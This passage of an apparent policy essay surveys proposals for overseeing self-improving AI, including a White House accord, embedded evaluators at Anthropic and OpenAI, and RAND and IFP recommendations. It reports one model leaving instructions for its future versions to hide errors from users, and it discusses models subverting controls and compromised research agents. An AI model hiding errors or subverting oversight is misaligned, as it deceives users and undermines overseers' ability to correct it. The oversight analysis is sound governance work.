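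The main American standard for managing AI risks is also voluntary. In it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, advises organisations to define who oversees an AI system, test it throughout its life, and stop development safely if the risk becomes unacceptable. An article in the National Law Review argues that this works only if a person can intervene while it still matters. Self-improvement weakens that ability, because the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one.

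The article's remedy comes from finance, where a broker must name the people who supervise its trading algorithms. A company would name a senior person who understands the AI system, is accountable for its conduct and has the authority to pause it. The remedy would also require documented human approval before a model modified itself or built its successor. Naming someone is easy and gives that person a strong reason to pay attention. But the approval rule, read literally, would cover every note that Claude Code saves about how to build a project. The article avoids this partly by scaling supervision to the system's autonomy.

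The newest voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or gaining access they shouldn't have.
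- An internal team checks that these controls work, and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator.

The accord's first layer covers training, so it applies to models before release, unlike most product law. The third layer is where the accord is weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator may see. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they would be setting them for their own inspection.

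Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, around the start of February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further than the accord. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The value of such a promise depends on what the evaluators can see, how independent they are and what they may publish, and a company can be open on one of these points but restrictive on another.

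Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups a month later.

| Evaluator | Access | Freedom to publish |
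|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, but without customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed questions, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence |

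The OpenAI pilots are narrower than METR's work at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites a related OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo can read training data and query unfinished versions of a model, but only within the agreed scope.

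METR will choose its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will look for problems during training.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes all four choices but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge because none offers the access an employee has. That seems right, though OpenAI calls this a first phase and may still fulfil the pledge. For now, an evaluator who can examine only the agreed models would struggle to find a problem in a model that nobody thought to include.

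**Independence.** Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but both companies choose who inspects them and can decline to renew an evaluator's access. Goodfire is the hardest of the four to consider an independent inspector because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that it turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. The reported refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its work mostly helps OpenAI rather than inspecting it for the public.

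**Freedom to publish.** Apollo's terms for conversations with OpenAI staff restrict what it can publish. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for redactions to protect confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

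As METR's redacted study of Anthropic showed, the right to describe what is missing can't replace the missing evidence.

### What RAND and the Institute for Progress propose

Embedded evaluators report on one company at a time, on terms each company negotiates. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, looks at the industry as a whole. It offers a taxonomy of the ways AI contributes to its own improvement, and favours policies that would work reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow.

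The RAND researchers found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor, though companies choose what to disclose. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 30 November supports the finding. It describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

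Sarma and colleagues also identify what outsiders would need to know to notice a change: how much of a company's research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. Companies do not systematically report any of these. The last would be the most informative and the hardest to measure, since a researcher and a model often develop an idea together.

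The RAND paper also treats research agents as a security problem. They have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Controls designed to detect only an agent's own misbehaviour could miss an agent that is following an intruder's instructions.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP's report discusses the letter. IFP thinks the term "pace" is too vague and defines it as a conditional plan. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress under this plan could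 still be much faster than it is today.

To prepare, IFP makes 23 proposals. The ones closest to self-modification are these:

- AI companies should voluntarily publish figures on automation, such as how often people review each type of task that they delegate to AI, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.
- Congress should require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and to report incidents.
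- The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should get at least $84 million a year and place its own staff inside AI companies.
- CAISI should write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs, including for models that keep learning while in use.
- CAISI and the industry should develop technology for verifying that a company or country is keeping to an agreement.

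Many of the other measures, such as tighter export controls on chips and more electricity for data centres, are meant to preserve America's lead so that it has more time to manage the risks.

Government staff inside the companies would address the complaint that companies choose their own inspectors. But IFP leaves publishing figures on automation voluntary. This is an odd choice, because RAND finds that these figures are missing, and the companies with the most worrying figures would have the least reason to publish them.

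Setting thresholds would also require agreement on what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has begun an $875,000 project on governing self-improvement, notes that nobody has agreed which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

### The case against new rules

Assessments, records and outside inspections take skilled staff away from other work. They can also cause delays, and IFP points out that slowing AI could slow economic growth and the search for cures. It therefore favours measures that would be useful even if automated research turns out to be harmless, such as giving the government more technical expertise. Revenue thresholds like California's exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. These concerns are a much stronger objection to requiring approval for each change than to requiring companies to report a few figures they probably collect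 anyway.

**Secrecy.** Anthropic defended its redactions by citing commercial harm, and it also argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors. IFP accepts that details of new breakthroughs might have to go only to the government. It thinks the risk is manageable for general figures, since the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of them already. For example, a competitor would learn very little about how to train a better model from the share of AI-written experiments that a person reviews.

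Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow may protect those companies from competition. Rules can also penalise careful developers if less careful ones ignore them. IFP says its proposals must avoid both problems. But under its plan, CAISI would advise the government on AI companies while placing staff inside them and paying them for safety research. An agency that close to the industry could come to see risks as the industry does.

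In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of OpenAI warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to bans on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would also hinder safety work. Companies use models to monitor agents, find security flaws and study how other models behave, and they would struggle to do this by hand at the same scale.

This is a good argument against a broad ban, but it doesn't apply to most of the proposals above. Ball supports embedded evaluators, disclosure of incidents, audits of safety practices and laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. The dispute is mostly about when a rule should apply. A rule that applied whenever a model wrote code for its successor would cover nearly everything the leading companies do, while one that applied only when no person directed the work would, on RAND's evidence, cover no system that any company has disclosed.
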